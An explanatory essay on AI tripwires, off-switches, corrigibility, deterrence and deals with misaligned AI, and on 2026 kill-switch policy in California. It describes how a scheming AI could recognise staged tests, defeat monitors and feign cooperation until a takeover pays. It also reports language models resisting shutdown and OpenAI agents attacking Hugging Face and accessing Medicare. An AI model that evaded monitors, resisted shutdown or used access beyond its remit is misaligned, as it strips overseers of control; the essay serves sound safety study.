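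Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, to sort its invoices. The warning sign might be an attempt to open files unrelated to invoices. The detector is a program that reads the computer's access log, the threshold is three attempts in an hour, and the response is to suspend the agent and call an engineer.

Each part can fail separately. The agent might do harm using only the invoices, so the sign would never appear. The log might not cover every file, and the threshold might be too high to catch a slow pattern of misuse. The response may also be too slow. If the agent could do serious damage within 30 seconds of its third attempt, and the program reads the log once a minute, the suspension will come too late about half the time.

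In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of tripwire, which monitor a system's behaviour, its abilities and the content of its thinking. A behaviour tripwire detects a forbidden act. Bostrom's example is a network port that appears to lead to the internet but triggers a shutdown when used. Designers can build such a tripwire without understanding how the system works inside. It should produce few false alarms, because an obedient system has little reason to use a port it has orders to avoid, but it catches only systems that attempt the forbidden act.

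An ability tripwire stops development when a system turns out to be much better at something than its developers expected. It can work before the system has misbehaved, but it provides no evidence about the system's goals and assumes that the system shows its full ability when tested. A content tripwire looks for something like a plan to deceive. It could give the earliest warning, since a plan comes before the act, but researchers can so far only partly interpret the internal processing of large neural networks. A detector can also search the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, but that text may omit or misstate what determined the answer.

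A manual off-switch works only if a person recognises the danger, judges it serious enough, and presses the button. People can respond to dangers that nobody listed in advance, but they are slow, they sleep, and a system that can talk to them may persuade them not to act. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that people will have fewer chances to intervene in time as machines become more autonomous. Designers of industrial machinery rely mainly on guards and automatic cut-outs, with an emergency stop button as a supplement.

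Industrial engineers also design some machines to stop by default. A train with a dead man's switch stops unless the driver keeps holding a control. An AI system could similarly run on a permission that expires every hour unless someone renews it, so that it stops if its supervisor is absent. Engineers also wire emergency stop buttons so that a broken wire halts the machine. Designers of a tripwire can likewise make the AI system stop whenever the detector stops sending a signal, though this will cause more unnecessary stops.

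Stopping a system can do harm, for example when it is halfway through moving a hospital's records. A milder response would block new actions and save the system's state, which investigators could then examine. Saving the state also partly answers Chalmers's moral objection to shutting down systems that may be conscious.

### False alarms and missed dangers

If dangerous runs are rare, most alarms will be false even when the detector is accurate. Suppose keepers run a system 1,000,000 times and 10 of the runs are dangerous. The detector flags 99 per cent of dangerous runs and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On average it will flag 9.9 dangerous runs and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real.

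The keepers may have time to check every alarm. If an engineer spends ten minutes on each, about 1,010 alarms will take 168 hours, or roughly four weeks of one person's work. A bigger problem is that engineers will get into the habit of dismissing alarms. At these rates, there is about a 37 per cent chance that 100 alarms in a row will all be false, and an engineer who has just dismissed 100 alarms is unlikely to examine the next one carefully.

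A stricter threshold, which requires stronger evidence to trigger the alarm, reduces false alarms but misses more dangers. Suppose it cuts the false alarm rate to 0.001 per cent and the detection rate to 60 per cent. The keepers can then expect about 10 false alarms and 6 real ones, so each alarm is much easier to take seriously. But they can also expect 4 dangerous runs to continue, compared with 0.1 before. The stricter threshold thus avoids 990 false alarms but misses 3.9 more dangers. The looser one is therefore better if missing a danger is more than about 254 times as bad as a false alarm, as it surely would be if the danger were a catastrophe.

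Keepers can often do better by combining two checks. They could use a loose threshold to pause the run and a slower second check to decide whether to end it. If the second check confirms 99 per cent of the dangerous runs and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, about 9.8 real alarms and 10 false ones will remain. This assumes the two checks make independent errors, but two detectors that look for the same sign will tend to miss the same runs.

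Real dangerous runs are too rare for testers to measure how often a tripwire's detector catches them, so testers have to stage some. They would need about 300 staged runs without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that the detector catches at least 99 per cent of runs like those. If a misaligned system could tell staged runs from real ones, the result would be weak evidence of how well the detector works on real runs.

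### The treacherous turn

A capable AI system might change its behaviour because a tripwire is in place. Bostrom calls it a "treacherous turn" when a misaligned system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. Its goals need not change, because cooperation serves them only while people can still stop the system.

For instance, a system might value lasting cooperation at 20 units, a successful takeover at 100, and a failed one at 0. It would cooperate as long as its chance of success was below 20 per cent. If its abilities grew and that chance rose from 5 to 19 per cent, its behaviour would not change. At 21 per cent it would attempt a takeover, which no one could have predicted from its long record of good behaviour.

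If the system can recognise a staged run, the measured detection rate measures only how well the detector works on systems that can't. In the worst case, the detector can't tell a misaligned system from a benign one and flags both at a rate of 0.1 per cent. The tripwire then stops an average of 0.01 dangerous runs, down from 9.9. Loosening the threshold won't help much, because the detector still can't separate dangerous runs from harmless ones.

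A detector's misses may also be correlated. If it had an independent 1 per cent chance of missing each of ten dangerous runs, the chance of missing all ten would be one in 10²⁰. But the ten runs may come from copies of one system that has learned what the detector looks for, and whatever makes the detector miss one run would then tend to make it miss the others.

Keepers can make tests harder to predict by keeping them secret and changing them often. Announcing a tripwire may deter a system, but it also gives the system information about what to avoid. Secrecy doesn't help, however, if developers just retrain the system after each alarm until a version passes. If each new version has a 2 per cent chance of being benign and a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned but undetectable, and the tripwire catches all the rest, the first version to pass has a one in three chance of being misaligned.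 Developers should therefore find out why an alarm sounded before they build another version.

The treacherous turn is a serious objection to relying on tripwires for the most capable systems, but it assumes a system that can tell tests from real opportunities, plan over a long period, and avoid giving itself away. Systems with only some of these abilities may make clumsy attempts first. Tripwires are most likely to catch those attempts, so developers should install them early, while failures still do little harm.

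### Why a system might resist shutdown

Even if the detector works, the shutdown signal still has to reach the system. A goal-directed system may have a reason to block that signal because of instrumental convergence.

A system whose only goal is to deliver parcels might expect to deliver 1,000 more if it keeps running and none if its operators stop it. If it puts the chance of a shutdown at 20 per cent, disabling its off switch would let it deliver 200 more parcels on average, so it has a reason to disable the switch if doing so means giving up fewer than 200 deliveries. A system with orders to deliver ten parcels by five o'clock would have much less to gain. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some language models acted to avoid or delay their own shutdown, sometimes despite instructions to allow it.

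Shutdown can also fail when the AI doesn't resist it. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect AI systems to make a growing share of decisions, which would make them increasingly hard to replace even if they stopped being subservient. If a city depended on an AI to run its power grid, officials might hesitate to shut it down even if the off switch worked. Operators can reduce this problem only by maintaining another way to do the AI's work.

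### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues, 2017) examines when a system would have an incentive to leave its off switch working. In the paper's model, a robot can perform an act, switch itself off, or propose the act and let a human decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it has incomplete information about what they are.

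Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the act is worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Its three choices then have these values:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the act if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

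The robot therefore does best by deferring. The human's decision to press the switch is evidence about what the robot was trying to achieve. But if the robot is certain that the act is worth +10, acting and deferring are both worth +10, so it gains nothing by deferring.

Human error makes deferring less attractive. If the human is wrong with probability *e*, whether the outcome would be good or bad, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*, which is better than shutting down as long as the human errs less than 43 per cent of the time. For a more confident robot that gives the good outcome a 90 per cent chance, acting is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11*e*, so it will bypass a human who errs more than 18 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain of +10 will bypass a human with any chance of error.

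This becomes dangerous if a robot grows certain of something false. Ryan Carey pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a system may start with mistaken assumptions about what people could want. It might then become confident in the wrong answer and treat an attempt to switch it off as a human error, so the switch would fail when people most need it.

Another assumption of the model is that the human knows as much as the robot. Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a robot may avoid shutdown even when it shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational. In the original example, a human who can't tell whether the act is worth +10 or −20 will stop it, because its average value is −2. A robot that privately knows the act is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and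 0 by deferring. Advanced systems will often know things their operators don't, so the problem is realistic.

These results don't apply to the parcel system, because they all concern a robot whose objective already depends on what the human wants. A human's decision to stop the parcel system carries no useful information about how to deliver parcels, so it gives the system no reason to defer.

### Designing a system that accepts its switch

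In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied the narrower problem that a system that learns from experience may learn to avoid being interrupted. They describe a robot that can work indoors or outdoors. When it works outdoors, a person sometimes has to stop it and carry it in from the rain. If the reward is 10 for an outdoor job and 6 for an indoor job, but people interrupt half the outdoor jobs and those bring no reward, outdoor work averages only 5. The robot then learns to stay inside, although nobody meant to teach it that.

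Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions don't prevent it from learning what would be best without them. They proved that Q-learning, a standard learning method, can have this property because it estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available choices will follow, whatever the system actually did next. Sarsa, a related method, needs a small modification because it learns from the choices the system actually made.

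The result removes one source of resistance, but it doesn't give the system a reason to protect the switch. A safely interruptible robot might still break the switch while doing something else. A language model can also learn what shutdown means from its training text, even if no one has ever interrupted it.

The wider problem is usually called corrigibility, after the 2015 paper *Corrigibility* by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues. A corrigible system cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. Soares and colleagues looked for a way to make a system shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press.

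A shutdown button is hard to design without giving the system a reason to block it or trigger it. If continuing to run is worth 50 to the system and shutdown is worth 5, it has a reason to protect itself from the button. If the designers raise the value of shutdown to 60, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them. Both reasons disappear only if the two values are exactly equal. Designers could adjust the reward for shutdown so that the values always match, an approach known as utility indifference. But an indifferent system wouldn't use any resources to keep the button connected, and might build a successor that ignores it. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

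*The Shutdown Problem* (2024), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, makes the difficulty more precise with three theorems about systems that pursue goals competently. Under some conditions that look innocuous, such systems will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. The paper also shows that patience makes this worse, which is a problem because people want patient systems for long projects. A system that earns one unit a day for 100 days, and counts every day equally, would give up as much as 100 units to prevent a shutdown today. If it counted each day half as much as the day before, it would give up only about 2.

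One of the usual conditions is that the system's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Even a slight improvement to either outcome turns exact indifference into a preference. Thornley proposes giving systems incomplete preferences instead. Someone who can't choose between careers in law and music will usually still be unable to choose if the law firm offers another £100 a year. A system could similarly lack any preference between a short run and a long one, while still preferring the better of two runs of the same length. It would then have no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown.

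Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave this way in small simulated grids. The results are encouraging, but developers shape a large model's preferences only indirectly through training, and nobody has shown that the model would keep such an unusual pattern of preferences in every situation. The proposal also needs conditions to cover choices with uncertain outcomes.

An external switch can work regardless of the system's design only while the system can't influence the switch, the people who control it, or the number of copies running. Once the system can influence any of these, whether the switch works depends on whether the design gives the system a reason to interfere. This is a matter of degree, since a system may want to resist but find it too difficult or risky. Confinement helps by keeping the switch out of reach, and weaker confinement is enough for a system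 that doesn't mind being shut down.

### Detection and response at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show that detection can be the slowest part of the process. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July, a week after it ended. OpenAI learned only in August that Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, had been accessed on 18 June, at least six weeks earlier.

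In both cases, an instant off switch would have made little difference without faster detection. The published delays may also understate the problem, because they come only from incidents that somebody eventually discovered.

Detecting an incident late can still help prevent another one. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. After a further incident on 20 September, it stopped the training run involved, and by 25 September it had said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Such a pause also stops systems that have triggered no alarm, which is expensive but makes sense when a developer doesn't yet know how many of its systems share the same fault.

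These pauses also differ from a tripwire because the company chose when to stop and will choose when to resume. A developer under commercial pressure might choose differently, which is one reason for governments to consider requiring a shutdown.

### Kill-switch policy

In policy debates, a "kill switch" usually means any device or procedure that lets people disable an AI model in an emergency. Governments have long required something similar on machines. European Union law requires an emergency stop on most machinery, except where one wouldn't reduce the risk. The EU's AI Act will require that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

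In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to implement shutdown capabilities, assess risks and submit to outside audits, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee.

Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026, when he signed an executive order on AI safety. The order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Despite some of the publicity, it did not itself require a kill switch. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the proposals under consideration, including having an independent organisation continually check that the switch worked and adding loss-of-control incidents, such as the Hugging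 Face attack, to the safety incidents covered by state law.

The independent check matters because a developer can install a shutdown switch that works in theory but fails in an emergency. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Jason Goldman, one of the four advisers, listed "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

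The recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

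Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language press account, describes a shutdown protocol in which companies would work with their cloud providers to halt training, disable agents and restrict access to the models. Independent experts would test the procedures regularly, including whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The developer would be responsible for acting first, and the state would step in only if the developer failed to deal with a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack.

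Regular drills test the human and technical parts of the response well. They can show whether a cloud provider answers the telephone at night and whether every known copy of the model stops. They are weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a real shutdown, since a model that recognised a drill could cooperate with it and still resist the real one.

A state order would be most useful against a company that could stop its model but refused. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reports that the power would also cover a developer that cannot contain its system. Ordering that developer to contain it would achieve little, and the state would need help from whoever controlled the computers, so it makes sense that the recommendations emphasize cloud providers. But according to Al Bayan, the panel acknowledges in its report that models already running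 on independent outside servers are difficult to disable. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and no order to the developer will stop it.

Officials would also face false alarms. On Al Bayan's account, a shutdown order would stay in force while courts considered a company's appeal. This prevents a dangerous system from running during months of litigation, but a mistaken order could keep a harmless and widely used system offline for just as long. The report treats a complete shutdown as a last resort, which should make mistaken orders rarer but could lead officials to wait too long.

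They could decide sooner if companies reported incidents sooner. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the panel wants to shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and Al Bayan adds that it would be 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that discovered an incident on 20 July would have to report it by 22 July instead of 4 August. But no such deadline would have revealed the Medicare access before OpenAI learned of it, so faster reporting must be paired with better detection.

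The people who test a switch also need to be free to say that it doesn't work. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. CalMatters reports that the panel recommended licensing auditors and considering whether state officials, rather than the companies, should assign their work.

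On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators were not due back in Sacramento until 7 December, which left them about 16 days to consider a new emergency power over some of the state's largest companies. If they took longer, his successor, Xavier Becerra, would inherit the proposal. Al Bayan reports that Becerra intends to work with legislators to turn the recommendations into law.

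A federal requirement would be harder to enact. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees some signs that kill switches might have supermajority support in the Congress elected in November, but he is less sure of this than of support for some other measures. President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives, so even if they all voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

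## Deterring an AI with threats and incentives

A shutdown switch can be useful even if nobody ever presses it. If a system would lose something by being shut down, and can predict which acts would lead its operators to press the switch, it may avoid those acts.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who developed much of the modern theory of deterrence during the Cold War, described deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as influencing another party's choices by influencing what it expects you to do. A locked door keeps out a burglar whether or not he knows about it, but a threat works only if he knows about it and believes the owner would carry it out. The owner must also be able to detect the burglary, and the penalty must take away something the burglar values.

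In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling added that a threat needs an implicit assurance. If a guard threatens to shoot a prisoner for taking another step, the prisoner has a reason to stop only if he believes the guard won't shoot him once he does.

### How the conditions apply to an AI

Keepers can easily tell a system about a threat by writing it into the instructions that every copy receives, but getting the system to believe it is harder. Testers often put AI systems in invented situations, so a system may think the threat is part of a test. It may also work out that shutting it down would harm its keepers. A company that can replace a system in minutes will shut it down readily, but a hospital that relies on the system for its records may not. One of Schelling's remedies was for the threatener to give up in advance the choice of whether to carry out the threat. A tripwire does this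 by stopping the system automatically, whatever its keepers would prefer at the time.

A threat also deters less if the keepers' detector misses violations. If the detector often flags innocent systems, the assurance that compliant systems won't be punished fails too, and a system that expects punishment either way gains little by behaving.

The hardest condition to meet is finding a penalty that matters to the system. Most people fear death, prison and poverty, whatever else they want, but an AI might not fear any of them. Because of instrumental convergence, a system with unfinished work has a reason to avoid shutdown. But a system whose only goal is to deliver ten parcels loses nothing if its operators delete it after the tenth.

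Copying makes this condition even harder to meet. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that developers could copy an AGI cheaply even if the first one was expensive to build. If a system values only its task, deleting one copy matters little to it as long as other copies carry on the work. The keepers would have to threaten the task itself, for instance by stopping every copy or cancelling the deliveries.

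An AI system with a long-term project is easier to deter than one that cares only about today's results, because it has more to lose and won't ignore a penalty just because it is due next week. But the concern for the future that deterrence relies on also makes a system resist shutdown.

### The break-even point

A simple formula shows how much threats and rewards can achieve. Suppose that complying with its keepers is worth *V* to a system. Defying them is worth *G* if it succeeds, and *P* if it fails and the keepers punish it. If the chance of success is *p*, defiance is worth *pG* + (1 − *p*)*P* on average. Provided that *G* is greater than *P*, this exceeds *V* when

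*p* > (*V* − *P*) / (*G* − *P*).

With *G* = 100, *V* = 20 and *P* = 0, the break-even chance is 0.2, as in the earlier example of a treacherous turn. Threatening a punishment of *P* = −100 raises it to 120/200, or 0.6. If the keepers instead leave *P* at 0 and raise the value of compliance to *V* = 50, the break-even chance is 0.5. Doing both raises it to 0.75.

Harsher punishment has diminishing returns. With *V* = 20, the keepers need *P* = −700 to raise the break-even chance to 0.9, and *P* = −7,900 to raise it to 0.99. No finite punishment can raise it to 1 while *V* is below *G*, because a system that is sure of success expects no punishment. A reward worth at least *G* would remove the motive even for that system, but if success means control of the world's resources, the keepers have nothing comparable to offer.

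Confinement lowers *p*, the system's chance of success. Suppose a system would have a 50 per cent chance of success over an open network. It would defy its keepers if the only penalty were shutdown (*P* = 0), but not if they could credibly threaten −100. If confinement cut its chance to 10 per cent, it would comply even if the only penalty were shutdown. A tripwire can also lower *p* by stopping an attempt partway, and it makes punishment after a failure more likely. If half of all failed attempts went unnoticed and the system carried on as before, the threat of −100 would be a weaker deterrent, raising the break-even chance only to about 0.43.

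However, deterrence depends on the system's own estimate of *p*. An overconfident system may attempt something hopeless despite the threat, although confinement would still stop it.

The larger threat is also hard to arrange. If shutdown is worth 0 to the system, *P* = −100 requires something worse than shutdown, such as undoing work it has already finished. If the system can suffer, some of these harsher threats would be cruel. Severe threats also make wrongful punishment more damaging. If a compliant system expected a 50 per cent chance of being wrongly punished at −100, compliance would be worth −40, and the break-even chance would fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

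### Rivals, rewards and law

Punishment is more credible when many parties can inflict it. Bostrom's incentive methods include placing an AI among other agents of similar power, where law, trade and reputation would give it reasons not to harm them, as they do for people. This requires a balance of power, because nobody could punish a system that gained a decisive advantage over all the others. Even a stable balance among AIs would not necessarily protect people, since the AIs could settle their differences at our expense.

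Bostrom also considers rewarding a system directly. Its designers would give it the final goal of collecting reward tokens, which are secret numbers too hard to guess, and its keepers would hand these over in return for good behaviour. The keepers could then set *V*, but only if the designers had succeeded in giving the system that goal, which is an internal constraint. The system would also have a reason to steal the tokens, so the keepers would still need to guard them.

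The economist Robin Hanson relies more on law. In a 2009 blog post, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly want a country whose people respect their property. He thought people should likewise care more about whether robots are law-abiding than about whether they share our values, and that people could prosper if robots kept the peace with us under the same law they used among themselves.

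In a footnote to his 2010 paper, Chalmers replied that an AI much more powerful than people, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human law. He added that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, so that older generations can save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. He argues that later generations should hesitate to break these contracts, because doing so might weaken the contract law their own society depends on. He grants that this approach would not work in every scenario, but considers it far easier and safer than trying to prove that no future AI could develop bad values.

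Whether Chalmers or Hanson is right depends partly on who would enforce the law. If only people could punish a superintelligence, Chalmers is right, because it would expect to win. Under Hanson's proposal, the AI would also have to consider how other AIs would respond, since they would need contract law for their own dealings. But those AIs would have reason to object only if breaking a promise to a human made promises between AIs less reliable. Human societies have often enforced contracts among their own members while seizing the property of outsiders, and AIs might treat humans the same way. Hanson seems aware of this danger, since he also advised making the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent than other distinctions.

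Another objection, from a commenter on Hanson's post, is that AIs could ruin people without breaking any law. Respect for law therefore protects people only while the law favours them. Because oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires, 100 trillion AIs might outvote 10 billion people to remove it from the atmosphere. Hyperinflation could also wipe out the savings that human retirees depended on.

### Rights that make peace pay

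In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that existing law leaves a misaligned AI with almost nothing to lose. Its owner can legally delete or retrain it at will. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, so the owner has a strong incentive to replace it. A capable system would expect to be replaced and try to prevent it. The owner gets most of the benefit of replacing the system, while much of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else.

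They model the result as a game in which AIs and humans each choose either to attack the other side, aiming to disempower it permanently, or to ignore it and pursue their own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and each get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen differently.

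Threatening the AIs with legal penalties does not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein compare this to capital punishment, which leaves no room for a heavier sentence. The break-even formula gives the same result. If a system lacks Schelling's assurance and expects the same fate whether it complies or fails, *V* equals *P*, the break-even chance is zero, and any chance of success is worth taking.

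A legal right not to be deleted might seem to make peace between humans and AIs stable. Salib and Goldstein consider a version in which people may still make AIs work for them but must treat them somewhat better. Suppose this moves 1,500 of the payoff from humans to AIs when the AIs submit. The AIs then get 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 they would get by attacking. The humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. Peace is now stable, though it depends on exploiting the AIs.

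This arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer can fix it. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves humans with less than 2,999. Humans would then do better by ignoring the AIs, and an AI that humans ignore does best by attacking. The promise is also hard to believe, because everything the right gives to AIs comes at humans' expense. If humans expected AIs to grow stronger, they would have another reason to break the promise early.

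Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them, much as corporations can. An AI might sell a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power to use on its own goals. Courts can enforce small deals, though not a promise between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Each small deal leaves both parties better off, and over many years the gains from trade could exceed anything either side could seize by attacking.

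The rights would also make ordinary deterrence possible. A court can fine an AI that owns money or ban it from a market, fitting the penalty to the offence. Such penalties could work even on a system that values only its task, because money and computing power help with almost any task.

Trade does not remove the danger completely. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the resulting game has two stable outcomes, cooperation and mutual attack, so each side still needs to trust the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that trade raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 7,000 for each side and leaves the rest of the table unchanged. The AIs then do best by keeping the peace only if they think the chance of a human attack is below two in three. If trade raised the value of peace only to 5,000, peace would be worth no more than a surprise attack, and any suspicion would be enough to start a conflict.

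The model also represents humanity as one player and AIs as another, although a single reckless company could start a conflict that most people did not want. Its payoffs are assumptions. Salib and Goldstein note that the starting position could be modeled in other ways, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### How strong an AI the incentives can hold

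The argument applies mainly to AIs of moderate power, which people cannot reliably control but which would take a real risk by fighting. People can control weaker systems without giving them rights, and a sufficiently powerful one could win without losing anything and would need nothing from people. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. An AI might still pay a person to maintain its servers so that it could spend the time on a more valuable problem. This holds only while keeping the person alive costs less than the work is worth, and they accept that it could fail if people and AIs competed for a scarce input such as energy.

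War also destroys things that both sides want. In one example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each would then expect 40 per cent of the original total, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each of them more than that. But if the AIs had a 90 per cent chance of winning, they would expect 72 per cent and humans only 8 per cent. Both sides could still prefer peace, but people might have to accept a very small share.

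Rights could make an AI more powerful, since it could spend its income on weapons, influence or research into improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, and would require them to disclose how they use their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if the AI had not yet harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any general right to privacy or to reproduce, because copies that coordinated could upset the balance of power with humans. Enforcing these rules would require people to detect violations by AIs that may be more capable than their inspectors.

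They also suggest making sure that an AI would lose a lot by attacking. An off switch that works only some of the time would help, as would an automatic system that crippled the production of advanced chips in an emergency. People could live without the newest chips more easily than AIs could, so the threat would be more credible than one that hurt both sides equally. But a false alarm could do great economic damage, and an AI that had already stockpiled enough chips would have less to lose.

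### Bargains and broken promises

Researchers have also proposed deals with AIs that would not have to wait for new legislation. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and a co-author suggest paying misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. They have in mind systems that conspire against people but have no reasonable chance of taking over, since early schemes are more likely to fail than later ones. A system strong enough to take over would probably refuse a deal. The paper opens with an imagined company in 2028 whose safety team does not know whether its latest model is scheming. A deal with that model might help the team prevent a takeover attempt by a more dangerous successor.

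The formula gives the value a deal must exceed for the system to accept it. With *G* = 100 and *P* = 0, a system with a 10 per cent chance of success should accept anything worth more than 10, while one with a 90 per cent chance would want more than 90. Better confinement lowers this threshold because it reduces the system's chance of success. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a journalist's account of these ideas, quotes a proponent: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

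How much people must offer the system also depends on how much it wants. Suppose they offer it 1 per cent of the world's resources. If that is enough to achieve nine-tenths of its goal, it should accept unless its chance of taking over is above 90 per cent. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, it should refuse if its chance is above 1 per cent. People cannot easily tell which kind of system they have, and one that always wants more has a reason to pretend that it is easily satisfied.

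The system would also have to trust the offer. Suppose it values ordinary compliance at 20 and a promised reward would raise this to 50. If it sees only a 20 per cent chance that people will keep the promise, compliance is worth 26, and the break-even chance rises from 0.2 to 0.26 instead of 0.5. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that a system might be this doubtful because people control much of what it remembers and perceives, so it has little independent evidence about whether they keep their word. The post therefore considers when people should refrain from lying to AIs, in the hope of making later promises credible.

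The need for credible offers conflicts with the way developers test for misalignment. Many tests work only if the system mistakes an invented situation for a real one, and the more often developers deceive systems this way, the less reason a system has to believe a real offer. Developers could reduce the conflict by reserving some form of communication for true statements, but they would have to follow that rule even when a lie would be useful, and systems would still need evidence that they had followed it.

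Negotiation is also riskier for the AI than for people. In *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny and colleagues point out that people may learn the system's secrets during the talks, while the system by default forgets them. They suggest that the company promise to compensate the system for this. A commenter on the post wanted the system to consider offers in private as well, but private reasoning would remove one of the keepers' ways of detecting a plot. Stastny and colleagues also warn that a misaligned system might be unable to prove that it was misaligned. Keepers who rewarded confessions might then reward false ones.

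*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* agrees that people's inability to make credible promises is a major obstacle, but considers it more tractable than earlier writers did. It recommends deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. This seems the most practical approach, though it suits some systems better than others. Keepers can give a system extra computing time today and let it verify that the time was provided. But a system whose goal lies decades away has to trust people for longer, and may want the money held by trustees it could sue.

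### Deterrence between states

Governments may also try to deter one another from building dangerous AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a nuclear attack by either side would have ruined both. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre. Rivals would intervene because a state that controlled such an AI could threaten their survival, and one that lost control of it would endanger everybody.

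The party under threat here is a government, so Schelling's conditions are easier to meet. Governments want to survive, they can exchange warnings through diplomats, and their rivals have long experience judging which threats they take seriously. The AI doesn't have to fear anything, or even know about the arrangement. It is still difficult for a rival to find out what a project is doing before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent, communicating the steps of escalation clearly, and building AI infrastructure far from cities. They argue that sabotage is relatively easy and that the major AI powers already face this kind of threat. The threat would be much weaker if a state could hide its project or protect it well enough.

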